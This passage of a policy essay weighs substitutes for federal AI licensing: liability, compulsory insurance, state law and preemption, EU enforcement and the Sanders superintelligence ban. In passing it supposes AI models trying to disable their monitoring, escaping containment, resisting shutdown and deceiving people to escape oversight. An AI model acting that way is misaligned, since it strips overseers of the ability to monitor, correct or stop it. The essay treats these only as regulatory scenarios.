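If the model clearly passed its tests, the published standard stops the order on the first day. An ambiguous result is harder. Suppose the model tried to disable its monitoring software in two of 1,000 tests, and the standard requires such attempts to be "rare". The assessor might honestly find against the company, and a judge would probably defer to the assessor. The company's best defence would be the record of other reviews. If two rivals had three such attempts in 1,000 tests and won approval, the secretary would have to explain the difference, and the timing of the testimony would start to look important. If no rival had taken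 the test, the secretary might succeed.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, he would get further. He could issue a provisional order on Friday without an assessment or a warning, and choose the officer who would run the hearing. Congress would learn of the order by Monday and might object, but could not lift it without passing a law. The order could keep the model off the market for 45 days unless a judge agreed to hear a claim of retaliation early. A longer block would need a final order with published reasons, which would give a court its first clear chance to stop him.

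He might also avoid issuing an order and instead telephone the company to ask it to wait a few weeks. The company can refuse, but it may fear what he will do next, and none of the safeguards in the table would apply. Congress could require officials to put every such request in writing and send Congress a copy within three days, as the bill already requires for formal orders. An official who made the request only by phone would then be breaking the law, and the company and his staff would have a specific violation to report.

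## Courts, states, foreign regulators and bans as substitutes

Someone who thinks no limits would hold back a determined commerce secretary can still want frontier developers restrained. Courts, state governments and foreign regulators can all put pressure on a developer without the president's agreement. Congress could also ban the most dangerous systems, in the hope that a ban leaves officials less to decide than a licence does.

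### Making companies pay for harm

People harmed by a product can sue the company that made it, which gives the company a reason to prevent accidents. The president can't dismiss the judge or the jury, and neither has to decide in advance how safe AI should be.

Lyons prefers lawsuits to government approval partly because each case would show which capabilities, uses and design choices injure people. The industry could then build its standards from the results. This works best when accidents are frequent and small, because the lessons from a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

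Lawsuits also give a company too little reason to prevent harms larger than it can pay for. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion loss. The expected harm is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. But victims can't collect more than the company owns, so the company expects to pay only 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If a $30 billion safeguard would remove the risk, the public should want it, but the company would lose money by buying it.

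If a company has assets worth *W* and a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, its expected payment is *p* times the smaller of *H* and *W*. Once *H* exceeds *W*, a worse disaster costs the company nothing extra.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed charging companies for the missing amount after smaller accidents that could easily have been disasters. In the example, the company's expected liability falls $90 billion short of the expected harm. Suppose the company also has a 10% chance of a warning accident, in which a model escapes and does $100 million of damage. An extra penalty of $900 billion for that accident would add $90 billion to the expected liability, and the company could just about pay it. But the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual damage, and this penalty would be 9,000 times the damage. A penalty of nine times the damage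 would add only $90 million to the expected liability. To impose the full penalty, a court would also have to believe the 1% estimate.

Shareholders risk even less than the company, because they can lose only what they invested. An essay in Common Dreams calls this limited liability hard to justify when no fund could compensate the victims. It suggests making executives and directors personally responsible if they override safety findings, with penalties that the company and its insurers would not be allowed to pay for them. The threat of prison may deter a chief executive even if he or she could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

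### What compulsory insurance would add

The law could require frontier developers to carry insurance, as it does drivers. Suppose the developer in the example must buy $500 billion of cover. Insurers would expect to pay out 1% of that, or $5 billion, and would charge at least as much. The developer's expected bill would rise from $10 billion to $15 billion, still half the price of the safeguard. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the developer had to buy at least $2 trillion of cover, and insurers may not have that much to offer.

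Insurance might help more through inspection. An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a developer, so it has a reason to examine the company's defences and lower the premium if they improve. The verifiers in the FRONTIER Act have a weaker reason to be strict because the bill protects them from most lawsuits. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, and it has no past AI catastrophes on which to base a price. If one insurer puts the risk at 1% and another at 0.1%, the second can charge a tenth as much and win the business even if its estimate is too low.

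Insurance for American nuclear plants is a partial model. Under a 1957 law, each plant's owner must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the plants contribute to a common fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety, and a similar pool could give frontier AI developers the same incentive. But the law caps what the industry owes, so the public bears any cost above the cap.

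Compulsory insurance has an advantage for people who distrust the government, because it lets a private firm stop a reckless developer by refusing to cover it. But if every insurer refused, the requirement would become a ban that no legislator had voted for. The Common Dreams essay proposes combining insurance with a federal licence and says that no administration should use the arrangement "to extract favors", but doesn't explain how to prevent that.

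### What states can do without Washington

State attorneys general do not work for the president. They can demand documents, enforce their state's AI laws and sue for fraud or negligence. In an emergency, they can ask a judge to order a company to stop a dangerous activity before it hurts anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so that state's rules reach much of the industry.

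States also offer an alternative to voters who distrust one party. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold 30 governorships after the November elections, and they won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas.

State officials can abuse their powers too. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A state usually has less leverage over a developer than a federal licensing office would, and another state may take the opposite view. But a company that has to satisfy both states may find it safest to make its models say nothing controversial.

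### The attempts to override state law

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. A moratorium only suspends the states' power to regulate for a time and need not set a federal standard, as the Center for American Progress explains. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off part of a federal broadband programme for states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that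 federal rules already displace some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

None of these measures repealed a state law, but federal pressure had some effect. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which mainly concerned biased decisions by AI systems. The state legislature replaced it with a weaker law in May, before any court ruled.

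In Utah, a letter from the White House may have been enough to stop an AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed that large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had passed the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia still won the Republican primary in June, beating a sitting senator with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

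The administration also asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption, welcomed this because it thinks Congress should decide. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have preempted state laws on model development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

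### The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act

A narrower clause in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), which followed in July, stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still apply general laws, regulate people who use AI, protect children and decide what AI their own offices buy. Lawsuits for ordinary fraud or negligence would probably still be possible.

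The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. But it isn't clear what "new" means for a law already in force, so a court might have to decide whether California could keep enforcing SB 53.

The clause also leaves a gap below the federal threshold. It stops states from requiring incident reports about any AI model, while the bill's own reporting duty applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If a company trained a model with slightly fewer and the model escaped, the company might not have to report it to anyone.

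State attorneys general could help enforce the bill, but an administration friendly to a developer could block their cases. If a state sues a developer over a violation and the US attorney general then sues over the same one, the state's case stops, and it resumes only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. A US attorney general who wanted to protect the developer might therefore file a weak case and settle it cheaply. Congress could prevent this by letting the state's case continue, or by having a judge review the settlement.

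Trahan's November outline of a revised bill would instead use "floor preemption", under which stricter state laws would stand. The Clean Air Act works in a similar way. Politico, cited by Lau and colleagues, reported that her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

A federal floor would protect the states' role but would also produce new disputes over whether a state law is stricter than the federal one. For example, federal law might require a report on four kinds of incident within 72 hours, while a state requires a report on two of them within 24 hours.

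Companies would also still face different rules in different states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that full preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the group's own assumptions. The association's president, Matt Schruers, made a more modest case at a panel on 1 December, saying that conflicting definitions would be hardest on small businesses and that what matters is "a harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could achieve this by matching the strongest state protections.

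If the federal government can't be trusted to enforce a national rule, a patchwork of state laws may be worth having despite its drawbacks. For the same reason, people who distrust the federal government should be wary of trading state laws for a federal law that the commerce secretary would administer.

### Europe's powers and Britain's promise

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

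These duties began in August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the limit is $1.5 billion. With only four months of enforcement by December, there is little evidence of how firmly the Commission will use these powers.

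An American president can't dismiss the European Commission's officials, but he can pressure their governments. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe. One that earns a fifth of its revenue there will accept European rules only while they cost less than that revenue.

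The larger weakness is that the Act mostly doesn't apply to a model until it goes on the market. It exempts earlier research, testing and development, and its preamble also excludes models that a company uses for purely internal work. Lawyers could argue over whether that exclusion covers a model that helps to build a commercial product, but the EU has no clear power to stop an American company from using a dangerous model in its own laboratory. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed an EU code of practice, promising to assess risks during development as well. This gives the Commission some information about models before release, but only because the companies agreed to it.

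Britain has expertise but no comparable law. The Labour government elected in 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reported that the government had not introduced them a year later, and proposed a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. The government's September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no frontier AI bill.

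A British law might not help Americans much. Ritchie and colleagues point out that Britain lacks both Washington's direct influence over the companies and the EU's power to shape markets. Britain can contribute more through its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation. The institute's findings could help people outside Britain judge a model when their own government keeps its test results secret.

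### A ban on superintelligence

A flat ban would come from Congress but might leave the executive less room for favouritism. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act later that month.

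The bill contains three different restrictions:

1. A permanent ban on any system that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.
2. A pause on models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has its full staff and has written safety rules.
3. A requirement after the pause for government permission to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them.

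The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* gives the threshold, and says the head of the department would adjust it every year. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the permission requirement, which makes the bill a licensing regime as well as a ban. The article also says the department could order a system disconnected from the internet or disabled.

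The ban also extends to "precursor" capabilities. Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*, a Spanish report on the bill, lists these as self-improvement, substantially speeding up AI research, entering protected infrastructure without permission, resisting shutdown, helping with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and deceiving people to escape oversight. Some existing models arguably have these capabilities already, including those that write code for their successors and those behind the break-ins of 2026. How officials read "substantially" would partly determine whether the ban covers products on sale today or only future systems.

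Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry, with possible exemptions for whistleblowers. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit the assets involved, though it could appeal.

The bill's supporters include researchers at frontier developers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, and Trump's opposition to binding rules makes a veto likely even if the new Congress passes one.

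### Does a fixed rule need less trust?

A licensing official decides case by case and so has many chances to reward friends, whereas a fixed ban sets the same rule for everyone in advance. But someone still has to define what is banned, look for it and punish those who build it.

How much trust this takes depends on what the law forbids:

| Prohibition | What officials have to judge | Who else can check |
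|---|---|---|
| No new data centres | Whether anyone is building one | Neighbours, journalists and satellite companies |
| No training run above a fixed number of calculations | How much computing a company used | Cloud suppliers, employees and inspectors |
| No AI that surpasses humans in most fields | Which fields, which people and which tests count | Mainly people with access to the model |

Sanders proposed the first kind of rule in March 2026, in a bill to halt the construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safety legislation (U.S. Senate, 2026). Outsiders can easily check whether a data centre is being built, so an official could hardly claim that one existed where there was none. But the rule would also stop data centres that have nothing to do with frontier AI, and rules that are this easy to check often forbid a lot of harmless activity.

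The ban on superintelligence is more precisely aimed but much harder to check. Suppose officials test a model in 20 fields and it beats human experts in 11. The model is illegal because it surpasses humans in most fields. If officials replace two of the fields it won with two that it loses, it wins only nine and becomes legal. The sponsors changed their definition within three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, which would have included many more models than the version they introduced.

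The pause also gives the president a lot of power over when it ends, because it lasts until the department is fully staffed. A president could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or end it by quickly filling them with friends of the industry. Congress could reduce this power by setting an end date that only a new vote could extend.

Better training methods could also bring dangerous models below a fixed threshold, as under the FRONTIER Act. Congress would have to lower the threshold regularly, or let the secretary do it and trust him not to set it at a level that exempted a favoured company.

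The method of punishment may matter as much as the definition. The government has to convince a jury beyond reasonable doubt to send an executive to prison, whereas a licensing office can harm a company by withholding permission. A criminal ban therefore protects fairly well against false accusations, but less well against an attorney general who prosecutes a critic and ignores a friend who did the same thing. Letting state attorneys general enforce the ban too would make such favouritism less useful.

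A simple limit on computing, with an expiry date and several independent enforcers, would require less trust in the regulator than a discretionary licence. The Sanders bill combines its ban with a new department that can license models and adjust the threshold. It would therefore probably require more trust than the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency power is temporary.

### How much each substitute covers

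| Substitute | Dependence on the president | Speed | Power to stop harm beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits and insurance | Low | Usually years, though a judge can act in days if the danger is clear | Weak, except when a judge orders a halt or insurers refuse cover |
| State laws | Low unless Congress preempts them | Some already apply | Moderate if the state learns of the danger |
| EU enforcement | Low, though he can threaten the EU with tariffs | Probably months | Strong for sales in Europe, weak for internal use |
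| Federal ban | High, because he can veto it and his officials enforce it | Slow to pass, fast once in force | Strong if inspectors find violations |

The hardest case is a model that never leaves the company. Suppose a developer discovers that an unreleased model keeps trying to escape, and continues to use it for research. Nobody has been hurt, so nobody can sue for damages. California will hear about the attempts only if they count as an incident under state law. The EU probably has no jurisdiction yet. A federal ban might make the research illegal, but inspectors would have to know about the research to enforce it.

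An insurer might find out during an inspection, but it would probably have a duty to the company to keep the information confidential. The quickest remedy may be for an employee to take the evidence to the state attorney general, who could ask a judge for an order within days. That would bypass the White House, but it depends on one employee being willing to risk their career.
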